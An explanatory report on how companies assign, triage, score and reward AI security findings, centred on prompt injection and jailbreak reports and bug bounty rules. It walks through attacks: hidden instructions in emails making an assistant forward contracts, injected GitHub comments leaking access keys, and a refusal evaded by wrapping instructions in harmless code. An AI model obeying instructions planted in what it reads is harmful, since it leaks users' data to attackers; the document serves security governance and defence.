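# Who owns AI security findings and release decisions inside companies

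## What is an AI security finding, and why is it hard to assign?

An AI security finding is a documented way in which an attacker can make an AI system leak data, take unauthorised actions or otherwise fail. Outside researchers report some of these weaknesses, and a company's own testers find others before launch. The company must then decide who will repair the weakness, who will check the repair, and who may release the product or keep it running despite any remaining weakness. Software companies have long had routines for this, but those routines are harder to apply to AI systems, largely because the weakness often lies in a model's learned behaviour, which programmers cannot correct by editing a line of code.

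A company's security team protects its systems and handles vulnerability reports, usually under a chief information security officer. The machine learning team gathers data and trains, tunes and evaluates models. AI developers also have a safety team, which assesses and reduces harm from what a model can do or tends to do. Many companies build products on a model rented from one of these developers, so the people who trained the model may work for another firm.

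### How a company handles an ordinary vulnerability

The usual definition of a vulnerability comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers and software makers deal with reported flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes it as "a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation" of a security policy, written or unwritten.

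Suppose the search box on a shop's website has a flaw called SQL injection. A visitor can type database commands into the box, and the database runs them and returns other customers' records. A researcher reports the flaw with steps to reproduce it. Someone on the security team then triages the report, which means deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is and who must act on it. The team can check that it is valid in minutes by repeating the steps. They can rate its technical severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a published scoring method. The report also needs a finding owner, the named person or team that must get the flaw fixed or obtain a decision to leave it. The owner is easy to choose in this case because a group of engineers maintains the search page.

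Those engineers change the query so that the database can only treat a visitor's text as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix removes the confusion between data and instructions at its root. The security team repeats the attack, sees it fail and closes the report.

Sometimes the owner cannot patch in time, perhaps because the shop will retire the site next month. An authorised manager may then sign an exception, formally called risk acceptance. This is a recorded decision to proceed with a known residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as an input filter or limited permissions.

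Public records of security flaws follow the same pattern. Security teams track many flaws by their numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a shared international register. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), every entry must name an affected product and should name the fixed versions. The system works best when a later version of the product removes the flaw.

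This process works well for some AI findings. In August 2026 GCVE, a public vulnerability database, listed a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of add-ons for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person consents to running code, and the fix was to upgrade to version 0.8.5. Findings are harder to handle this way when the weakness is in the model's behaviour.

### An email assistant that leaks

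Suppose a company has an email assistant that can read an employee's inbox, summarise it and send messages. The company rents the underlying model from a supplier. An attacker sends the employee an email with instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the latest contract in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the email and sometimes forwards the contract. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows them.

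Suppose that one such message succeeds 4% of the time (this figure and the ones that follow from it are invented too). If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 20 messages, this is 1 − (1 − 0.04)^20, or about 56%. A filter that cuts the success rate per message to 0.5% still leaves about a 9.5% chance. The attacker needs 17 messages for a better than even chance without the filter and 139 with it. Sending 139 emails costs almost nothing, though the security team could notice a burst of that size.

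Real attempts are not independent in this way. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published test results for its own and competing models. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, while the formula gives about 38%. The likely reason is that the average mixes easy targets with hard ones, and repeating an attack on a hard target adds little to the chance of success.

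An attacker who learns from failure, by contrast, can succeed more often. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), testers designed new attacks for a Claude model from October 2024. Their best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The 56% for the email assistant therefore illustrates the effect of repeated attempts, and companies should not treat it as a forecast.

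### Where the ordinary process fails

Someone on the security team who tries the attack on the email assistant ten times has a 66% chance of seeing no leak, and may therefore reject a valid report. The report may also lack what engineers need to act. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, and where and through which channel the reporter used it, but most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

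It is also not always clear whether a report describes a vulnerability. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, machine learning and legal experts, gives the example of sunglasses, which can defeat a facial recognition system whether or not the wearer means any harm. The CVE rules forbid excluding a flaw solely because the technology is AI, but they advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A researcher who gets a new message past the company's filter may therefore not have found anything that belongs in the CVE register, even though the contract still reaches the attacker.

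Severity depends less on the model than on what the company has connected to it. Hidden instructions that hijack an email assistant would be only a nuisance if the assistant could do nothing but write summaries. CAISI tested five hijacking tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but success varied widely between tasks, and the potential damage varied much more.

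Engineers who look for the cause of an AI security finding will not find a faulty line of code. A language model receives the user's request and an attacker's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed because the model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Other AI weaknesses come from an interaction between training data and the training algorithm, which Musser and colleagues note is hard to predict before training is complete.

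Often the closest equivalent to a patch is retraining the model, which can be expensive, may not work, and can make the model worse at its normal job. An email assistant trained to distrust instructions in emails might ignore a colleague's legitimate request to move a meeting. If a company continually retrains its model on new data, attacks and fixes may not carry over from one version to the next. Small code changes fix most software flaws, though some can't be patched, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) acknowledges. By contrast, many of the best-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have studied one of these, doctored images that fool image classifiers, for over a decade with little progress.

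Retesting goes wrong for the same reason as triage. If the product team changes something and then runs the attack 20 times without a leak, that is weak evidence that the change worked, because an unchanged assistant would pass this test 44% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 0.5%, the testers would need about 600 independent attempts without a leak, and even those would cover only the attacks they thought to try.

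Even so, the experts at the workshop thought the existing process was broad enough to extend to AI, without creating a separate one. They warned companies against handing the work to security teams without extra training and resources. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from ordinary ones. It also found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reports.

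### Who could act on the email finding

At least five groups could do something about the leak, and each controls a different part of it.

| Who | What they can change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | What the assistant may do, for example by removing its power to email outside addresses or by asking the user to confirm | The model's tendency to follow hidden instructions |
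| Machine learning team | Tuning, training data and tests, so that the model gives less weight to instructions inside emails | The supplier's base model, if the company rents it |
| Platform team (the engineers who run shared services for several products) | Common filters, permissions and logs | What each product asks the model to do |
| Security team | The severity rating, monitoring and the response to an attack | Usually, the product's code and the model |
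| Model supplier | The model itself and its built-in safeguards | What customers connect the model to |

Each group has some grounds for assigning a finding to another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a consensus that model developers are mainly responsible for security vulnerabilities. A dissenting comment placed the weakness in the AI system as a whole, outside the model. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and has some interest in the answer, similarly argues that a model's statistical behaviour, including its susceptibility to attack, is not a vulnerability in CVE's sense, and that application designers must deal with it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its AI working group's view that most issues arise in applications of models.

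The register's rules contain a useful test, though it does not settle the argument. When several products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each gets its own entry if that other product can be used securely. If it can't, they all share one entry. Spring and colleagues note that for flaws in communication protocols, the shared entry makes clear that the protocol's designer has to fix the flaw.

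Companies may well be able to use language models securely. David C passes on the suggestion that a model reading a stranger's email should have only the privileges the company would give that stranger. On that view, the product team owns the email leak because it connected the model to outgoing mail. The product team could fairly answer that an assistant without outgoing mail is worth much less to customers, and that the supplier sold the model for this sort of work.

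Anthropic's results give some idea of how much each group's changes reduce successful attacks. In web browsing tests, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against the model Claude Opus 4.8 without added safeguards. Replacing it with the newer Claude Opus 5 lowered the rate to 3.7%. Keeping the older model but screening what it read and blocking dangerous actions lowered the rate to 0.08%. With both changes, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios of ten attempts each, though 1,290 failed attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% if the attempts were independent. Anthropic was testing its own products, but the results suggest that a company that rents its model can reduce the risk without waiting for the supplier to improve the model.

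### Four separate jobs

Owning a security finding involves at least four jobs: discovering the weakness, fixing it, verifying the fix and accepting any remaining risk. Companies often speak of these as one job.

In the example, an outside researcher finds the leak. The product team fixes it as far as it can, by limiting outgoing mail or adding the filter. Someone who did not build the filter should verify the fix by inventing new attacks, since the builders have already blocked the ones they know. A manager with authority over the product should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, weighing a 9.5% chance of a leak per 20 hostile messages against the value of the assistant. The security team can explain that figure, but explaining the risk does not give the team authority to accept it.

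Problems arise when a company mistakes one job for another. Security practice distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. The filter is a mitigation, so if an engineer marks the report "fixed" when it goes live, the company has accepted the remaining risk without anyone deciding to. Musser and colleagues expected AI companies to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online more often, because full repair may be impossible. That makes deciding whether to accept the remaining risk more important than it is for ordinary software.

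### Security and safety

Whether the finding goes to the security team or the safety team depends partly on the distinction between security and safety, which the field applies inconsistently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, from causes such as design faults or misjudged goals, while security concerns resistance to deliberate attack. By this definition, it is a security failure if the email assistant forwards the contract because an attacker told it to, and a safety failure if it forwards the contract to the wrong Maria with no attacker involved. Other bodies use the words differently. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts malicious use under safety.

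Safety and security both depend on the model's behaviour. An assistant that follows instructions too readily will make more innocent mistakes and be easier to attack. Requiring confirmation before it sends emails outside the company would help with both problems. However, according to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), the safety measures developers had built into language models reduced accidental harm but left clear gaps that a determined adversary could exploit. A safety team's good test results are therefore weak evidence that the email assistant will withstand an attack.

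The label also affects where a report goes. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability reward programme and sends content violations to separate channels. Two researchers may use much the same technique, one to make a model leak a contract and the other to make it write something forbidden, and their reports can still go to different people first.

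## Who looks after AI security in ordinary companies?

In most of the ordinary companies that researchers have studied, nobody clearly looks after AI security. These companies build or buy AI for their own business, unlike the few developers that train the leading models. The most detailed evidence comes from studies published between 2020 and 2023, before most companies used language models, so it is best treated as historical. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that more companies have since given someone the job, but the surveys disagree about who has it.

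The older studies deal with adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. For example, an attacker can poison a model by tampering with its training data, or evade a finished model by altering its input, such as by wearing sunglasses to avoid facial recognition.

### The first studies, 2020 to 2022

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including large companies, small businesses and government bodies. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing its systems, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations considered AI security important to their business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly different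 figure, with 25 of 28 lacking the right tools.) Only six organisations, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

The security staff were mostly worried about phishing and malware, and one analyst called attacks on models "futuristic". Many also assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow already resisted these attacks, because the toolkits came from large technology companies. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust models.

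All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells such services. They left out startups, and 22 of the 28 organisations were in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where people think about attackers more than people in most fields do. Neglect of AI security was therefore probably at least as common in other organisations.

Small companies had similar problems. For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Lukas Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at companies with fewer than 200 employees, asking them to draw how their machine learning systems worked and mark where attacks and defences might come in. Four saw attacks on models as someone else's responsibility. One called the subject a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the weak point would be the client. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability to attack models.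 The same people accepted that ordinary threats, such as stolen passwords, were real. But one participant had already seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud.

Some of these companies had safeguards without knowing it. Three participants kept people involved in checking their systems for reasons unrelated to security, but these checks also make some attacks harder. Such a company could drop the checks to save money without realising that this made it easier to attack.

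*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners recruited through the researchers' own contacts and online communities. It focused more on attacks and defences than on who was responsible. Organisations had more protective measures, such as incident response plans, if they had already experienced an attack, expected one or had used models in production for longer. Company size made no significant difference. These are correlations, but they are consistent with companies acting after something goes wrong.

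Twenty-four participants said someone had circumvented their AI systems, though only five described something the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning. In one case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them. It isn't obvious who should have caught this. The data scientists would see a worse model, the manager of the labelling contract would see delays, and the security team might see nothing. The sample probably leans towards people who already cared about the subject, since nine others declined after seeing the questionnaire, saying they knew too little or that it was not relevant to them.

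In an early attempt to say who should do this work, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, proposed dividing it by the point of attack. Software developers would clean incoming data, network and IT security staff would protect communications and servers, and data scientists would deal with the model itself. This was a position paper with no evidence from companies, and it did not settle who should make sure that each group did its part.

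### Why the work went undone

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what happened inside companies. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and analysts, almost all recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The participants had one to 14 years of experience, and their projects included sales forecasts, property valuations and the transcription of phone calls. The researchers left security out of the job advertisement to avoid attracting people already interested in it. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average and began with questions about each person's work, to see whether security would come up unprompted.

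Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. One had proactively tested a model for adversarial attacks, but none monitored a model for them. Only one reported a dedicated team.

Several participants tested their models in other ways. One promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model with any input they liked. Such testing is good at finding awkward inputs, such as very large numbers, but is unlikely to find a carefully designed attack. At some companies, security staff tested the servers and data connections around the model, but those tests did not cover weaknesses in the model itself.

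Mink and colleagues attribute much of this to the way companies separated their teams. An attack on a model can enter at one stage of the work and do its damage at another. If an attacker plants doctored examples in the training data, the people who collect the data or build the model have to catch them, but the harm appears only when the model is in use. Participants who knew only part of this process could assume that someone else had checked. Several data scientists in the study did not know how their colleagues gathered or processed the data, a data engineer knew little about what the model builders would do with it, and one participant trained on the data the client sent.

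Several participants had just as little contact with the security team. One data scientist and manager, who worked on banking products, had never worked on a project with the security team but was not very concerned, because they relied on it as the first line of defence. But clients could query the company's models, and ordinary security measures do not stop an untrustworthy client from using queries to extract information about the training data. The security team may not have known that anyone was relying on it to prevent this.

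Responsibility for security was also undefined. One participant said that nobody in particular was responsible. Others named a security programmer, a web developer, "the security guys or the IT guys" or the owner of the company, whether or not they knew anything about machine learning. A few took on some responsibility themselves. One removed private information from a dataset unasked, because it seemed the right thing to do. Other participants did only what the company's rules required, which did not include defending the model.

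Even participants who liked the idea of defences expected other business goals to take priority. One had projects "squeezed into very short time intervals" and saw no time for security work. Another thought a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant thought a bank would refuse to lose money through lower accuracy, and the security staff would have to adapt. Another expected customers to accept lower accuracy if the alternative was the collapse of the project.

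Hardly anyone outside the team pressed it to consider AI security. Participants learned what their projects, clients and compulsory courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training was about passwords and phishing. The main exception was a data scientist working on military intelligence, who saw such attacks all the time and had colleagues with expertise in both security and machine learning. Even that data scientist's team had to persuade its data suppliers that the threat was real.

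These problems reinforce each other. A team with no duty to test its model has a weak case for requesting time to do so. If nobody monitors the model either, managers see no attacks that would justify the expense. Grosse and colleagues found more defences at companies that had experienced an attack, but a company can react only to attacks it notices. Mink and colleagues' recommendations include assigning the responsibility explicitly and supporting security advocates within machine learning teams.

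### How far the 2023 findings apply

Mink and colleagues looked for obstacles to defences and did not try to measure how common each one is. If the 21 participants had been a random sample, one dedicated team among them would be consistent with a true share from 0.1% to about 24%. But they were not randomly sampled. They were young, mostly male and available on a freelancing site, and a freelancer may know less than a permanent employee about who does what in a company.

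None of the 21 participants worked in security, so the study lacks the security teams' view. When a data scientist says the security team is isolated, that team might answer that nobody told it about the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues did interview security staff, but asked less about how the teams worked together.

The technology has also changed. Most participants worked on models that predict or classify. An attacker who distorts a sales forecast can cost the company money, but an attacker who manipulates a language model connected to an inbox could also make it email a contract to a stranger. A company that rents a language model may not need a data scientist. The engineers who connect the model to the inbox then make the most important security decisions, and the supplier takes over much of the work on training data. The gap between data collectors and model builders has probably become,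 in part, a gap between the supplier and its customers. Short deadlines and a lack of demand from clients are likely to matter as much as before, since neither depends on the type of model.

### What surveys have found since 2025

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and separately tested teaching exercises on 15 students. They recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so some of the evidence may be older than the publication date suggests. Five of the professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, and the answers did not support the idea that company policies dealt properly with attacks on machine learning. Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models; the survey found no such link for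 a background in machine learning. That fits the 2023 interviews, but the researchers ran six such tests on 12 people, and the links with security training and security work would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Some organisations have run larger surveys asking directly who is in charge, but all of them have something to sell. ISACA, a professional association that sells credentials in AI risk and security, polled more than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and related jobs for its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals for *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). Google, which sells cloud and AI services, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Security Magazine reported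 on a 2025 survey by Acuvity, an AI security vendor, and Microsoft has published figures from its own undated survey.

| Survey | Question, as the publisher summarises it | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error? | Board or executives 28%, don't know 20%, chief information or technology officer 18%, chief information security officer 13% |
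| Cloud Security Alliance, for Google | Do security teams take the lead in AI protection? | Yes, in 53% of organisations |
| Acuvity, in Security Magazine | Who leads AI security? | Chief information officer 29%, chief data officer 17%, infrastructure teams 15%, chief information security officer 14.5% |
| Microsoft | Does the company have a dedicated team for AI security? | Has one 45%, plans one 35% |

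The 53% and the 14.5% could both be true, because a security team can do most of the work while the chief information officer, to whom it may report, is formally in charge. IT and security professionals may also overstate the role of security teams. "AI protection" is also a loose term. In the Google-funded survey, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their main concern, compared with 12% for attacks that compromise the model and 10% for poisoned data. Some of the security teams that lead AI protection may therefore be guarding data much as before and paying little attention to the model's behaviour.

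ISACA asked who answers for harm afterwards, and that may not be the person who must fix a finding. The most useful result is probably that 20% of respondents did not know, because they worked in jobs where people were most likely to know. The share was the same among the 681 people questioned in February 2026 for the European part of the poll, as *Compare the Cloud* reported in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential*.

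Many companies also have no chief information security officer to give the job to. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 49% of organisations reported having one in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

### What security leaders and testers report

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) gives the security team's perspective, which the 2023 interviews lacked. IANS, which advises security leaders, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers. IANS says companies deployed AI first and left their security teams "responsible for decisions they didn’t make". The data scientists in the older study had expected security staff to take care of the problem, and some security leaders now seem to have inherited it without much say in what the company built.

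Responsibility for AI security had not yet led to much testing. Two thirds of the organisations had a separate AI policy, but 71% had never tested their AI systems against attacks, and 37% said this was not currently a priority. Only 19% had defences that detect prompt injection. If a researcher reported the leaking email assistant to one of these companies, the security team would usually have no prompt injection filter to adjust and no earlier test results to compare with the report.

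*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports from the same survey that security chiefs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10, while those with immature programmes rated theirs at 7.8. The gap may reflect better protection, but it may also reflect confidence, since the security chiefs were rating their own companies.

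Security staff can also be unsure who is responsible for the AI they use themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with people who monitor company systems for attacks and were considering using language models to help. One asked who would be responsible if the model made a mistake.

Some organisations have people whose job is to attack their AI. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it, some of them at universities. In several organisations, the same people had to find weaknesses and work out how to fix them. This avoids the lack of communication between teams that the 2023 study described, but it can leave nobody independent to check the fixes. Testing often took place after the product was finished and just before release, when the design is hard to change. One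 tester recalled furious managers ordering a stop to the attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. Most of the testing concerned harmful content, so the study is only indirect evidence about who handles a leak or a hijacked assistant.

There is less evidence about agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending email. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agent developers often leave security to the language model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who cannot fully judge the risk. This is a general observation, and the paper gives no count of companies. The developer of the email assistant, for example, might rely on a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions, even though the model is the component the attacker is trying to fool.

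If the assistant started forwarding contracts, the company would first need someone who could switch it off. In the ISACA poll, 32% of respondents believed their organisation could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, 7% thought it would take longer, and 56% did not know.

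## How does a reported weakness get an owner?

A report usually gets an owner in two steps. Someone on the receiving team classifies the problem, then looks for the people who control the part that has to change. The classification affects which team reads the report next, how soon anyone must act, whether the researcher gets paid and whether customers hear about it.

### Choosing a label

Companies mostly choose between four labels: security vulnerability, safety or abuse problem, quality defect and expected behaviour. The email assistant's behaviour could fall under any of them. If a stranger's hidden instructions make it forward a contract, most security teams would call that a vulnerability. If its own user persuades it to write a convincing fraudulent invoice, that is abuse. If it puts Tuesday's meeting on Wednesday, the product team has a quality defect. If someone gets it to recite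 its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, the company may call that expected behaviour. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. According to TecnetOne, a security company, Microsoft declined four reports about its Copilot assistant from the engineer John Russell as outside its criteria, including one about system prompt exposure.

The label also affects which remedy people expect. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a security vulnerability as a loophole that requires a fix, and an abuse risk as often inherent to a useful feature, which the company should usually leave on and protect against misuse at scale. The email leak fits either description, since customers want an assistant that can forward mail. A triager who calls the leak an abuse risk has partly decided that the assistant will keep its ability to send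 email.

Companies commonly base repair deadlines on severity. Microsoft rates vulnerabilities in its AI systems from Critical down to Low, but it marks reports of harmful or misleading output only as in or out of scope for investigation. Because those reports have no severity rating, a deadline based on severity can't apply to them.

The label given to a weakness can affect how freely the researcher may discuss it, as Anthropic's two bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, show. The policy Anthropic posted in May 2026 for flaws in its infrastructure and code lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its own rules. It pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful biological questions.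 Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to discuss even a resolved jailbreak.

### What four suppliers accept

The table compares Microsoft's severity classification and *Copilot Bounty Program* with the rules of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's rules come from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025, which *How we're securing the AI frontier* describes (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). OpenAI's rules come from the safety bounty it announced in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic's come from its policy of May 2026.

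| Supplier | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks and other content problems | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | No severity rating and no Copilot bounty, but researchers can report them as "AI derived harm" | Microsoft Security Response Center |
| Google | Accepted if it makes a product leak data or take an unauthorised action | Outside the bounty; users report them through the product's feedback button | Bounty programme for attacks, AI safety teams for content |
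| OpenAI | Accepted by the safety bounty if it hijacks an agent at least 50% of the time | Outside the public safety bounty, with occasional private campaigns | Safety and security bounty teams, which can pass reports to each other |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned by name | Outside the security bounty; researchers use a separate address or the jailbreak programme | Security bounty for code and infrastructure, separate channels for model safety |

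Google appears to exclude prompts that only change what a model writes and accept those that make a product do something. That would explain why press accounts of its launch seem to disagree. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed prompt injections and jailbreaks as out of scope, but NoypiGeeks, a technology news site, described one attack that Google wanted reported, in which a malicious prompt makes an AI summarise someone's emails and send them to an attacker. Kotsovinos and Flynn favour sending content problems through the feedback button because it records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need for diagnosis.

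Microsoft rates prompt injection by its consequences and by whether the victim has to act. An attack that takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions in that user's name, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim must click something. Microsoft rates other attacks by what they expose. Copying a model through its answers, for example, is Critical if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are confidential and Low if they are public.

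The category also affects the award. In Microsoft's bounty program for the consumer version of Copilot, a top-quality report of a Critical flaw earns $8,000 as "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, $12,000 as information disclosure, and $30,000 as code injection. Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies, so a researcher who has made Copilot leak data has good reason to describe the leak before the prompt.

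Under its earlier rules, OpenAI directed reports of model problems to a separate form and offered no reward. The company's reason, as TechTarget reported, was that these problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its 2026 safety bounty accepts some of them, including hijacked agents. OpenAI still applies part of its old reasoning to harmful flaws outside the bounty's listed categories, and will consider a reward if discrete steps would fix them.

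Anthropic leaves the most to the judgment of the person triaging a report. Its security policy covers infrastructure and code but excludes "issues related to model content and responses". If a hijacked assistant leaks a file, both the model's response and the code that allowed the leak are involved, so the triager has to decide whether the policy applies.

### The email finding under two sets of rules

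Suppose the company behind the email assistant has copied Microsoft's rules. Its security response team accepts the report as a vulnerability because an attacker can obtain another person's contract. The team then rates the leak Important if it counts asking for a summary of the morning's mail as user interaction, or Critical if it regards the request as something the user would have done anyway. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, but it sets no minimum success rate, so the example's 4% success rate would not rule the report out.

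Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes a weakness, published in March 2026, that let hidden instructions in emails or files manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot's summaries and potentially disclose information. It has a CVE number and a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, based on the assumption that the attack requires some action by the user. Without that assumption, the score would be 8.2. The scoring formula has no field for how often an attack works, but a scorer who treated a 4% success rate as a sign of high attack complexity, and kept the rest of the original entry, would get 5.9, which is Medium instead of High. Reasonable people could therefore set quite different deadlines for fixing much the same email leak.

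If the company has copied OpenAI's rules, its safety bounty covers this attack, but only if it works at least half the time. At a 4% success rate, the triager could decline the report, pass it to the security bounty or look for another category that fits. The researcher might answer that a batch of 17 messages has a slightly better than even chance of success and should count as one attempt. OpenAI's announcement does not define an attempt, so this is arguable.

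The 50% rule spares triage staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce. But it is a poor measure of risk for an email assistant, because an attacker can keep trying. A company could use such a rule for rewards and still keep a separate record of rare but damaging leaks.

If the product had been Microsoft's own Copilot in Outlook, the date would also have mattered, because Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event.

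### Finding the team that can fix it

Even a correctly labelled report may reach the wrong company. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes one case. Tenable contacted the code-hosting service GitHub on 9 July 2025 about a weakness in Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. GitHub replied on 15 July that Tenable had to use its bounty portal, which Tenable said it could not do. On 6 August Tenable noticed that the assistant's code had become public and that its security instructions directed reports to Microsoft, GitHub's parent company. Microsoft opened a case the same day, four weeks after Tenable first contacted GitHub.

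After a month-long search for an owner, Microsoft declined the finding and decided that no fix was needed. It believed the problem was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature of its code editor that asks users whether they trust a folder, should deal with it.

GitHub's current rules list the Copilot Chat extension for that editor as a Microsoft product and direct reports about it to Microsoft. Microsoft in turn refers reports of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. These instructions save time when the researcher can tell which part failed, but someone who sees only a leaked contract may be unable to tell whether the model, the editor or a connecting service was at fault.

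OpenAI's rules for moving reports between its two bounty teams mention "ownership" as well as scope, which suggests that its triagers consider who can act. But none of these public rules specifies which engineer or manager becomes the finding owner. They get a report into a queue, where it can sit without an owner. For the email assistant, the triager could reasonably name the product manager as the first owner, because the product team can remove the assistant's ability to email outside addresses while the supplier looks at the model. Later work on the model would need a separate owner.

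### Two disputed reports

On 25 October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that hidden instructions in a document could make Anthropic's Claude send a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's own account, explains that this was possible because Claude's default network settings let it contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it was a model safety issue. On 30 October it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

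According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic told Rehberger this after he published the attack. It is hard to know whether the company would have noticed the mistake otherwise. Its May 2026 security policy still excludes problems with model responses and doesn't specify where prompt injection belongs, so another triager could make the same mistake.

The attack also shows why it is hard to rely on reproducibility when triaging reports. It worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, until he surrounded them with harmless code.

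In the second case, one kind of attack worked on three suppliers' products. The researcher Aonan Guan hid instructions in the titles and comments that AI coding agents read on GitHub, and the agents gave away passwords and access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid Guan. Anthropic received his report in October 2025, raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November. GitHub first dismissed the version affecting its Copilot agent as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

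Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a finding with a severity rating of 9.4. It had added a warning to its documentation, and its May 2026 rules set a $100 bounty for reports that lead to a documentation update. That rule probably explains the payment, although The Next Web does not give the company's reason. If so, the payment was based on what Anthropic changed and the severity rating on what an attacker could do, so both could be correct. A manager who saw only the payment would badly misjudge how serious the finding was.

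### Why suppliers keep the scope narrow

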